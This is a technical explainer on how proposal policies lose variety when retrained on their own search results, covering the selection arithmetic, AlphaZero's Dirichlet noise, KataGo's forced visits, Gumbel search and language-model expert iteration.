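# Exploration collapse when search results are distilled back into a proposal policy

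## The loop of proposal, search and retraining, and how narrowing is measured

Exploration collapse is a loss of variety that can occur in machine-learning systems that improve by training on their own best work. Such a system has a proposal policy, or proposer, which is a model that assigns probabilities to what to try next, such as a move in a board game, an answer to a mathematics problem or an idea for an experiment. A search then uses extra computation or real experiments to look for something better than the proposer's first guess. The next step is distillation, which here means any training that makes the proposer more likely to produce what the search selected. The cycle then repeats with the retrained proposer.

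Versions of this cycle produced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and much of the training of language models for mathematics and code now uses it. But the search mostly tries options to which the proposer already assigns a high probability. Low-probability options get few trials, so they have few chances to do well and gain probability in the next round. If the best option is among them, the search may stop reaching it before any trial shows how good it is.

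### Why the loop can improve on its starting point

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the loop expert iteration. The expert is a tree search, which works through sequences of moves and replies. The apprentice is a neural network trained to imitate the expert's moves without searching. The apprentice then guides the next tree search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate. In experiments with the board game Hex, later apprentices outplayed earlier experts.

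A model can improve by training on its own output because the search tests that output. Take a proposer that solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. Eight attempts contain at least one correct solution about 57% of the time. If a reliable check can identify that solution, training on it gives the proposer new information about which of its guesses was right. Training on solved problems can also raise the success rate on similar problems that no attempt has yet solved, making the next search more likely to solve them.

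For language models, the search is often just repeated sampling, and each complete sampled output is called a rollout. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, sampled 96 answers to each training question, discarded wrong answers and duplicates, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. On grade-school word problems, two rounds raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 41% to 48% when it gave a single answer. Performance then levelled off.

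Even a more elaborate search depends on its proposer. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's search approximately shifts probability towards high-value moves, subject to a penalty for departing from the proposer's distribution. The penalty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of simulated lines of play, so the search often needs many simulations to override the proposer. A move that the search never visits gets no improved estimate, which is one reason AlphaZero's designers added random noise at the root of the search.

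Distillation can use reinforcement learning instead of imitation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, the model produces answers, an automatic verifier scores them, and an update directly raises or lowers their probabilities. The verifier might be a program that compares the final number with the known solution. It replaces the trained model of human preferences that earlier methods used.

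The most common algorithm for the update is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, practitioners often sample far more answers per prompt than with older algorithms (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

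### Measures of spread and of success

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Multiplying each option's probability by its base-2 logarithm, summing the results and reversing the sign gives the entropy in bits. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and two bits when four options are equally likely.

Entropy depends on what one counts as an option. In a language model, it is easiest to compute over the next token, the word or word fragment that the model is about to produce. Researchers call a fast fall in this quantity during reinforcement learning entropy collapse. But Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that entropy does not measure content, so ten rewordings of one proof can have the same entropy as ten different proofs. A model's wording may therefore stay varied while nearly all its outputs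 follow the same few approaches. This narrowing of approaches is called diversity collapse, and detecting it requires grouping outputs by approach. For research ideas, the natural groups are method families, whose members share an underlying approach, such as changing the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce).

Success can be measured by mean reward, the average score of a batch of rollouts, or by best reward, the highest score in the batch. One can improve without the other. Mean reward matters to someone who will use the first answer a model gives, while best reward matters to someone who is looking for one new algorithm and can test many candidates.

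Where the reward is simply right or wrong, the best-reward measure becomes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. They also found that the best sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the output distribution as it rises, depends on k. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, so the more random sampling lowered pass@1 but raised pass@100.

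Pass@k saturates at large k, which makes it easy to misread. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) considers the case of eight training rollouts per problem. One correct rollout suggests a success rate of one in eight, and at that rate the chance that 256 attempts all fail is about 1.4 in a million billion. Further training on such a problem cannot visibly improve pass@256, so any real increase in the range of problems the model can solve has to come from those where all eight rollouts fail. Some of these are already solvable with more attempts. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail about two times in three, yet 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Pass@k also doesn't measure how many different routes to an answer the model can find, since one remaining route is enough for the problem to count as solved.

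### How selection changes the shares

The basic narrowing follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a proposer divides its attempts among several directions, and that direction i has an initial share pᵢ and a success rate sᵢ. The system keeps the successes and discards the failures, so a fraction pᵢsᵢ of all attempts survives from direction i. Refitting the proposer to the survivors makes its new share proportional to pᵢsᵢ. The second round multiplies by sᵢ again, and after t rounds

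pᵢ(t) = pᵢsᵢᵗ / Σⱼ pⱼsⱼᵗ.

The formula multiplies the initial share by the success rate t times, so modest differences in success rate compound. For example, an imaginary research proposer has three directions: adjusting training settings (A), changing the loss function (B) and redesigning the network (C). Their initial shares are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and their success rates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

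| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Entropy (bits) | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 1.30 | 45.0% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 1.16 | 46.0% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 1.1% | 0.67 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 94.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 49.5% |

At the start, the proposer tries A six times as often as C. Ten rounds later it tries A almost a thousand times as often, although C's success rate is still three fifths of A's. Over those rounds, the system's entropy falls by more than three quarters, while mean success rises by four and a half percentage points.

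Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their model, a person picks a favourite from K samples, with better samples more likely to win, and the next model trains only on the favourites. In the limit of large K, each round multiplies an option's share by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales the shares to sum to one. The average of that exponential reward rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and the variance shrinks to zero. As the rounds continue, the probability concentrates entirely on the highest level of reward that the initial distribution reached. This assumes that each new model fits its training distribution exactly, with no sampling error.

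Now suppose that one in ten of C's successes, or 3% of its attempts, is a discovery worth ten ordinary successes, while the check still registers only pass or fail. The chance that a batch of 128 attempts contains such a discovery falls from about 32% at the start to less than 0.4% after ten rounds, and the expected value of the best attempt in the batch falls from about 3.9 to 1.03. Yet the mean value of an attempt, counting each discovery at its full value, rises from 0.477 to 0.495, so anyone watching only the mean would conclude that training was going well.

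The calculation assumes fixed success rates, but real training changes them. A proposer trained on A for ten rounds will probably get better at A, and may also get better at C if the skills carry over. Improvement at A would speed up the narrowing, while improvement at C would slow it.

### Losses through chance

So far C has only become rare, but with finite batches it can disappear. At a share of 0.1%, a batch of 128 attempts contains no attempts from C in about 88% of rounds, and no successful ones in about 96%. If the proposer refits exactly to its retained samples, a single round with no successful attempt from C sets C's share to zero, and no later round can restore it.

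A neural network rarely assigns an option a probability of exactly zero, but a rare option can go many updates without being sampled. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses this for GRPO. An option with probability p appears in a group of K rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For a probability of 0.1% and a group of eight, that is 0.8%, or about one group in 125. In the other groups, the update gives the option no direct support, and increases elsewhere take probability away from it. The paper calls the loss irreversible, though its calculation shows only that recovery is very slow and unlikely. Training on related problems could still revive the option, but a proposer that learns only from its own samples has no reliable way to recover it.

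Chance also narrows the distribution, even when A, B and C have the same success rate and the formula above would keep their shares constant. A direction with a 10% share may supply nine or seventeen of the next 128 retained successes. Refitting makes that proportion its new share, and nothing pulls the share back. Geneticists call this process genetic drift. It also occurs in estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which search by repeatedly refitting a simple probability model to selected candidates. *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) describes it there as "an unfortunate accumulation of the small random movements" in the absence of a clear signal.

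With exact refitting to n samples, the probability that two independent attempts belong to different directions is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/n each round. With 128 retained samples, it halves in about 88 rounds. Eventually only one direction remains. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that each option's chance of being the survivor equals its initial share, so C would survive in one run in ten, regardless of merit. Total collapse takes on the order of n rounds, but options drop out along the way, and *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives bounds on how many distinct ones remain after a given number of rounds.

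*Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in EDAs* (Doerr, 2019) proves matching results for a yes-or-no choice that does not affect the score. When the model refits completely to its selected samples, the expected time until the choice becomes fixed grows in proportion to the number of those samples. When the model moves only a fraction ρ of the way towards them, that time increases by a factor of 1/ρ². Larger batches and smaller steps therefore slow the drift but do not remove it.

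Lochab and colleagues observed the same outcome under GRPO in an experiment small enough to track every probability. Their policy chose among 20 outputs, three of which were correct and equally rewarded. When those three started with equal probabilities, the policy concentrated on just one of them in each of five runs, favoring one output three times and each of the others once. When their starting probabilities were in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy concentrated on the initially most likely output in every run, and did so sooner.

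Researchers disagree about whether chance alone causes this narrowing. According to Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, GRPO gives all correct answers the same score, so their relative shares would change only through the noise of finite batches. Lochab and colleagues also find a systematic effect. The expected change in the log of the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities, so the more frequent answer's lead grows on average. The disagreement seems to come from how each models an update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model a continuous change in the probabilities themselves, so answers with equal scores grow by the same proportion. Lochab and colleagues take gradient steps on the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and a more frequent answer contributes more to each step. Both accounts predict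 that probability concentrates on fewer answers, though actual networks share parameters between answers and may not follow either model closely.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) extends the argument from single answers to whole strategies. According to its analysis, under GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO, probability shifts between strategies faster than it shifts among the answers within a strategy. If so, a proposer could lose a family of methods while its proposals within the remaining families still varied considerably, and token entropy might barely reflect the loss.

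### Justified and premature convergence

Narrowing is not a fault in itself. A chess program that stops considering a losing move has learned something. Ferbach and colleagues derive a limit in which all probability is on the best reward level present at the start. That limit is desirable if the reward measures the right thing and the initial distribution included the best option. Convergence is justified when the proposer abandons options that have been adequately tested and are worse by the standard that matters. It is premature when the options lost through bad luck or too few trials, or because the score did not measure what was valuable in them.

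Concentration on one of several equally good options falls between these cases. Lochab and colleagues prove that the RLVR objective has the same value for every distribution that places all its probability on correct answers, whether on one answer or evenly on a hundred. Narrowing therefore does no harm on the training problems, but it becomes harmful if circumstances change and some answers stop working. If a proposer uses three routes equally often and one stops working, it loses a third of its successes, whereas a proposer that has kept only that route loses all of them.

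In the three-direction example, entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.30 bits, but whether this narrowing is harmful depends on the goal. The final distribution is close to ideal for someone who wants reliable small improvements, but the system has abandoned C, the only direction that could have produced a discovery. Over ten rounds of 128 attempts, only about 36 of the 1,280 attempts go to C, and there is roughly a one in three chance that none of them is a discovery. The check records any discovery as an ordinary pass, so the evidence used to abandon C could not have shown its worth. In a real system, from board games to research ideas, distinguishing harmless narrowing from the loss of a possible discovery requires going back to the abandoned options and giving them the trials that the proposer no longer would.

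## AlphaZero: random noise at the root of the search

AlphaZero is a good first case because a board game has a complete list of legal moves and a definite result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a network with random weights and trained it only on games the program played against itself. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. The designers added random noise to the network's move probabilities to keep the search exploring.

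### One training step

The network takes a position and outputs a prior, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the game's result for the player to move. During training, the program runs 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation starts from the current position, called the root, and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages this value into its estimate for every move along the line.

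At each step of a simulation, the search takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, which Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, write as

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average value found so far for move a in position s, and P(s, a) is the move's prior. N(s) counts the search's visits to the position, N(s, a) counts its visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. It shrinks as the move's own visits accumulate, so the measured value gradually takes over from the prior. (A later section covers a system that uses a similar rule to choose among past solutions.)

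After the last simulation, the program converts the root's visit counts into the search's policy, π. In the simplest setting, a move with 400 of the 800 visits has a share of 0.5. The program picks its move from these shares, plays the game to its end and records the result z. It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights.

The first term trains the value v to predict the result. The second is the distillation step, which trains the prior p to match each move's share of the search visits. A move's value affects this target only by changing how often the search visits the move.

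*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) notes that if every move has the same value, visits are roughly proportional to the priors. The training target is then close to the prior, so training changes the policy little. But visits are whole numbers, so a move with a prior of 0.001, which gets 0.8 visits on average in 800 simulations, usually has a target of either zero or 1/800.

### How a move with a tiny prior fares

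The problem is worse when a familiar move already looks good. Suppose the favourite has a prior of 0.8 and a value of 0.2, while another move, X, has a prior of 0.001 and a value of 0.6. X is much better, but the search has not tried it. For simplicity, let c equal 1, ignore all other moves and assume that each move returns the same value on every visit.

In Trudeau and Bowling's description of AlphaZero, an unvisited move starts with a Q of zero. After 800 simulations, X's score is 0.001 × √800, or about 0.03, while the favourite's is above 0.2. X would get its first visit only after more than 40,000 simulations, about fifty times the budget. Because X gets no visits, its training target is zero, the same as if it lost the game at once. Training then pushes its prior below 0.001, which makes a visit in the next search even less likely.

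The starting value of an unvisited move strongly affects when the search first tries it. When noise is switched on, KataGo, the open-source Go program that Wu describes, starts an unvisited root move at the estimated value of the position. Under that rule, the search would not try X until about the 800th simulation, unless the noise happened to raise X's prior probability.

### Dirichlet noise

At the root, AlphaZero replaces each prior p(a) with

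P(a) = (1 − ε) · p(a) + ε · d(a).

For each search, the program draws new values of d(a) from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random non-negative numbers that sum to one. The weight ε is 0.25, so three quarters of the new prior comes from the network and one quarter is random.

The distribution has one parameter, α, which controls how evenly it divides the noise among the moves. The smaller α is, the fewer moves receive most of the noise. Silver and colleagues used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. As a result, roughly ten moves share most of the noise in all three games, although a chess position has around 35 legal moves and an empty Go board has 362, counting the pass.

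Now suppose X draws 0.3. Its prior becomes 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.076, which is 76 times its original value. If the favourite draws almost nothing, its prior falls from 0.8 to 0.6. X then gets its first visit after about 20 simulations, and further visits depend on the value that visit returns.

| Case | X's prior in the search | Visits to X out of 800 | X's share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
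| No noise, any value | 0.001 | 0 | 0% |
| Noise, X has value −0.4 | 0.076 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Noise, X has value 0.6 | 0.076 | about 760 | about 95% |

If X is bad, its bonus gives it two more visits over the rest of the search. If X is good, it gets nearly all the remaining simulations, and a move the network gave a probability of one in a thousand becomes almost the whole training target. The noise only has to get the move tried once, because the search then needs few simulations to determine whether it deserves more.

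Such a lucky draw is rare for any particular move. With Go's settings, a given move on an empty board gets a noise value of 0.3 or more about once in 5,600 searches. Silver and colleagues' Go run included 21 million games, so every possible opening move would have had thousands of such chances. A position deep in a game may occur only once in training, and there the program depends on the network generalizing from similar positions. This kind of noise also requires a complete list of options to spread over, and there is no such list for research ideas.

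AlphaZero adds noise only at the root. Further down the tree, the search uses the network's priors unchanged, so it can still miss a strong reply with a low prior. Noise can raise that prior only if the game reaches the position where the reply can be played, because that position is then the root.

### Sampling the moves played

AlphaZero's second source of variety is how it chooses a move after the search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), the journal version of the work, describes two methods. To explore, the program chooses moves with probability proportional to their visit counts. To play as strongly as possible, it always chooses the most visited move.

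A temperature τ covers the range between these by raising every visit count to the power 1/τ before converting them into probabilities. Suppose three moves have 60%, 30% and 10% of the visits. At a temperature of 1, the program plays them with those probabilities. At 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 they become 47%, 33% and 19%.

Root noise changes which moves the search examines, while temperature changes which games the program plays and therefore which positions it learns from. Temperature cannot make the program play a move with no visits, because that move's probability is zero at any temperature. It also weakens play, so AlphaZero used it only in the opening. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), a post from a volunteer project that reproduced the program, reports that AlphaZero used temperature only for each side's first 15 moves in training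 games.

That restriction measurably affects how many distinct positions training reaches. Trudeau and Bowling trained AlphaZero on Connect Four, sampling the first ten moves of each game, and counted the distinct positions reached at each depth. The curve of these counts bent abruptly downward at depth ten.

### Visit counts and unvisited moves

The shortage of visits for unlikely moves also appears in the theory from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, in which the search approximately balances value against a penalty for departing from the prior. In the exact solution, move a receives the share

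λ · p(a) / (κ − Q(a)),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and κ is the number that makes the shares sum to one. The strength λ equals c√N / (|A| + N), for N simulations and |A| legal moves. With c equal to 1, 800 simulations and 362 legal moves, it is about 0.024.

Under this formula, every move with a nonzero prior keeps some probability, however poor its value. Visit counts, by contrast, give an unvisited move a target of exactly zero, which the paper lists as one of their three weaknesses. PUCT is deterministic, so a move with a small prior may need a very large search budget to get even one visit. The other two weaknesses are that small budgets limit the target to coarse fractions, and that when the search finds a good line late, it needs many more simulations before the visit counts reflect the discovery.

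In the paper's experiments, replacing the visit counts with the exact solution gave much steadier results at small search budgets. This fixes the rounding and the delay but adds no information about unvisited moves. The formula needs a value for every move, and for those moves it has only a default.

### What the noise costs

In the worked example, the noise gave X three visits even when X was bad. X's share of the target was then nearly four times its original prior, so distillation slightly raised the probability the network gives to a poor move. Trudeau and Bowling describe this problem and a second one, which is that the program also plays its training games with the noise on, so the value output learns from the results of weaker play. The noise is random, so over many positions it does not favour any one kind of move. It flattens the target and slows learning.

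A smaller search budget makes the leak worse. With 50 simulations instead of 800, the bad move in the example gets only one visit, but that visit uses 2% of the search and makes up 2% of the target instead of 0.4%. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) add in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that noise can make the program play worse than the network alone would, for instance when the network's policy was already optimal.

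Some researchers have therefore reduced the noise or dropped it. When Trudeau and Bowling tuned ordinary AlphaZero, they kept the noise weight at 0.25 for Connect Four but lowered it to 0.1 for 9×9 Go. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers (2022) removed Dirichlet noise in *BRExIt*, a study of expert iteration on Connect Four, and list this among the changes they needed to train within their computing budget.

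### Forcing visits, then removing them from the target

In informal tests, Wu noticed a different weakness. The noise may promote a good move whose merit appears only several moves later. The first evaluation is negative, so the search drops the move before discovering that it is good. In the example, X would get three visits because of its early value of −0.4, even if a deeper search would have raised that value to 0.6.

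KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum number of visits to every root move that has received at least one. The minimum is √(k · P(a) · N), where P(a) is the prior after noise, N is the total number of visits so far and k is 2. For X, with a prior of 0.076 and 800 simulations, the minimum is 11 visits instead of three. Because of the square root, the minimum grows more slowly than the total, so a bad move takes up a smaller share of a longer search.

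Most promoted moves are bad, and on its own this rule would teach the network to prefer them. KataGo therefore prunes the target before training on it. It finds the most visited move, then subtracts up to the forced number of visits from each of the others, stopping where PUCT would have chosen the move without being forced. It also deletes any move left with a single visit. In the example, a bad X drops from 11 visits back to three. If X turned out to be good, it would keep its visits because PUCT would have chosen it anyway.

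Pruning separates two decisions that AlphaZero ties together: how widely to search and what to teach the network. Wu expected the best amount of spread to differ between them. In a two-day training run, removing both forced visits and pruning lowered KataGo's rating from 1329 to 1276 Elo, which gives the stronger version an expected score of about 58% against the weaker. Training without them took about 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength. The benefit was small early in the run and larger later. Wu removed the two together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better exploration and how much from a cleaner training target.

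KataGo also limits the noise in its training games. At the start of the main run, it chose its move on three quarters of turns with a quick search of 100 simulations and no added noise. On the remaining quarter, it ran a full search of 600 simulations with noise, and only these full searches supplied training targets.

### Sampling moves without replacement

Danihelka and colleagues removed Dirichlet noise and redesigned the search at the root because AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search does not visit every root move. Using a small number of simulations on the most probable moves does not solve the problem. In their example, three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling a move from these probabilities gives an average value of 0.2. A search limited to two simulations that tries the two most probable moves will choose a move with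 value 0, so the program does worse with the search than without it.

Gumbel AlphaZero draws a random number for each move from a Gumbel distribution and adds it to the move's raw score, or logit. It then searches only the moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing moves from the prior without replacement, so even a move with high prior probability can be selected only once.

The search then runs a knockout among the chosen moves. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applied the method to chemical plant design, gives the schedule for 200 simulations. Sixteen candidates get three simulations each, the best eight get six more each, the best four get 12 more each, and the last two get 28 more each. Every stage ranks the moves by the sum of their Gumbel number, their logit and an increasing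 function of their measured value.

If the measured values are correct, this does at least as well on average as the network's own policy. Without the value term, the top-ranked move would be an ordinary draw from that policy, and adding the term can replace that move only with one of equal or higher value.

Gumbel AlphaZero also changes the training target, building it from values instead of visit counts. Each unvisited move is given the average value that the network's policy would earn. The move therefore keeps its logit, and its probability changes only through rescaling, so it is no longer marked down because the search didn't visit it.

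Danihelka and colleagues tested the changes on 9×9 Go in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules from experience. Standard MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. The Gumbel version also matched or exceeded standard MuZero on the 19×19 board with 400 simulations, where the standard search already works well.

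Dirichlet noise and Gumbel sampling treat moves with very low priors differently. Suppose that one Go move has 80% of the prior, move X has 0.1%, and hundreds of other moves each have a small share of the rest. If Gumbel sampling draws 16 moves without replacement, X is among them about 7% of the time, compared with 1.6% with replacement. If X's prior were a thousand times smaller, its chance of being drawn would shrink by nearly the same factor. Its chance of receiving a large amount of Dirichlet noise would not change, because that noise doesn't depend on the network's prior. Gumbel sampling wastes fewer simulations on hopeless moves, but it gives less help to a good move whose prior is close to zero.

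### Starting games from chosen positions

Trudeau and Bowling instead changed where training games begin. AlphaZero always starts from the opening position and samples moves only early on, so its training games have little variety in their later stages. Their method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions and starts many training games from one drawn at random. One version archives positions from earlier games, while another archives positions that the search only considered. Noise and move sampling then apply from the new starting point, which spreads exploration over the whole game.

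Each method was trained 30 times. On 9×9 Go, the Go-Exploit versions won 75% to 80% of games against ordinary AlphaZero after a third of training, and 64% to 67% at the end. On Connect Four, they had no consistent advantage halfway through training, but won 59% to 64% of games at the end. Several versions worked best with less randomness in their moves than AlphaZero needed, as one would expect if the varied starting points already provided some of the exploration.

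Better exploration is only one possible explanation for Go-Exploit's gains. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit completed about twice as many games per training step. Each finished game gives the value output an independent result to learn from. The main gain was in training speed. On 9×9 Go, all methods approached similar final win rates against a fixed reference opponent. On Connect Four, AlphaZero could match Go-Exploit's final win rate with other settings, but took longer.

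A program can also avoid the problem of tiny priors by having no proposer. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network that only estimates values. Their program evaluated the position after each legal move, then moved at random 30% of the time and otherwise played the move with the best value. On Connect Four, 7×7 Hex and a set of artificial games, all with known solutions, it learned more accurate values than AlphaZero and needed much less computation. The two programs also trained their values on different targets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exploration. Evaluating every option is practical with 7 or 49 legal moves, but not when the options are all possible answers or experiments.

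### Whether the network keeps what the search preferred

Noise leaking into the target matters only if the network learns to favour the moves its search happened to favour. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, measured how strong this effect is. They wrote a rule-based module that recognises urgent tactics, such as blocking an opponent's four in a row in Gomoku (where five in a row wins) or saving stones from capture in Go. The module changed only the prior at the root of the search. Its output never entered the network, so the network could learn from it only through the search's targets and the positions the games reached.

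Li and colleagues trained three groups of networks from identical starting weights. The first group used ordinary search. In the second, the module raised the priors of urgent moves, and in the third it restricted the search to those moves whenever there were any. They then tested the networks with the module switched off and recorded how often each found a forced defence.

| Training search | Gomoku, module off | Go, module off |
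|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Module raises priors | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Module restricts moves | 26.3% | 33.8% |

The networks learned part of the preference, and gentle reweighting taught it about as well as banning the alternatives. Most of the behaviour still came from the search, since switching the module back on raised the third group to nearly 100% in both games. What the networks learned also transferred poorly to new kinds of pattern. The third group's advantage over ordinary training was 17.3 percentage points on held-out examples of familiar patterns, but 1.3 on kinds of pattern absent from training.

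These networks were small and trained for only 40 rounds. The module also pushed in a consistent direction, unlike random noise, so the result applies more directly to a search with a standing bias. Such a bias can enter the proposer's weights through the root prior alone and remain there after the search changes.

### Blind spots in strong Go programs

AlphaZero explored widely by ordinary standards. Silver and colleagues report that it discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings without help and played each of them frequently during training. It also beat Stockfish in matches that started from each one. But strong players choose these openings, so these results provide little evidence about positions that strong players avoid.

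In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such positions in KataGo, which had both root noise and forced visits. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's search was similar to KataGo's, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. They started the adversary from random weights, partly to encourage exploration, and trained it with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

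The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched version without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough search to make it stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version with ten million simulations per move, the new adversary still won 72%.

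Most amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. It beat KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided. Wang and colleagues also describe separate work in which Timbers and colleagues beat a private copy of AlphaZero in 65% of games when the copy used 800 simulations per move.

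Root noise is probably part of the explanation, because it promotes individual moves and is redrawn every turn. The ring attack takes a long series of moves that would lose against an ordinary opponent, so the noise would have to promote one after another while the search rated them as bad. In self-play, the opponent also has the same habits, so it is unlikely to punish a mistake that neither side recognises. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have already found the easy exploits, leaving those it seldom reaches.

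But poor coverage may be only part of the explanation. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically against the attack, even though their training data included the relevant positions. The network may evaluate ring-shaped groups poorly even after training on examples of them. If so, more varied exploration would not be enough.

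## Language models retrained on their own selected answers

A language model has no list of legal moves to spread random noise over, so an approach it never samples cannot enter its training data. Still, in a loop that only fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, the first few rounds tend to widen what the model can do.

### Early rounds that found new solutions

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) applied expert iteration to Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In each round, their 774-million-parameter model searched once for a proof of each of about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. They then retrained it on human proofs and the successful proofs from every round so far, with duplicates removed. Each retraining began from the same base model, so small distortions in the weights did not build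 up across rounds.

After eight rounds, the share of held-out theorems that the model proved in a single attempt had risen from 56.3% to 62.6%. The share it proved within 64 attempts also rose, but by less, from 72.0% to 75.8%.

The clearest evidence of new ability came from 5,600 artificial inequalities at seven levels of difficulty. Polu and colleagues supplied example proofs for only 100 separate, easy inequalities. The retrained models eventually proved six of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, while repeated sampling from the first model without retraining proved none. The model had evidently learned steps from proving easier inequalities that it needed to prove harder ones.

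Polu and colleagues did not report how much the proofs of any one theorem varied. Havrilla and colleagues, in arithmetic experiments with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, counted distinct solutions by exact wording and by sequence of calculations. Both counts rose for two rounds. The variety of calculations then levelled off or fell slightly, while single-answer accuracy kept rising slowly. After four rounds, almost every solution from the larger model had unique wording, although its variety of calculations had peaked two rounds earlier.

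The early rise occurred because some of these models had only been pretrained and could barely do the task, so they had few correct solutions to vary. The larger one answered 3% of grade-school problems correctly at first and 40% after five rounds, and its pass@96 rose from 27% to 83%.

Self-generated answers can also be more varied than a fixed set of human ones. When Havrilla and colleagues trained the smaller model on human-written solutions for four passes instead of two, single-answer accuracy rose from 36% to 41%, but pass@96 fell from 76% to 72%. The average number of distinct correct solutions per training question fell from 3.7 to 2.9. Expert iteration reached a pass@96 of 80%, only four points above the model trained for two passes. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that their models explored little beyond what they had learned in earlier training.

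### Recursive training without a filter

The term "model collapse" usually refers to a different loop, in which models train on output that nobody has checked. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text. The model wrote a continuation of every passage, and the next generation trained on those continuations instead of the originals. Successive generations became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. They wrote more passages to which the original model assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced.

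Rare content disappears first because a finite sample can miss it, as could happen to direction C in the three-direction example. If a kind of passage makes up one in a thousand, a sample of a thousand passages will miss it about 37% of the time. A kind that makes up one in a hundred will be missing from only about one in 23,000 such samples. The beam search that Shumailov and colleagues used in this experiment probably made the loss worse, because it looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling each in proportion to its probability.

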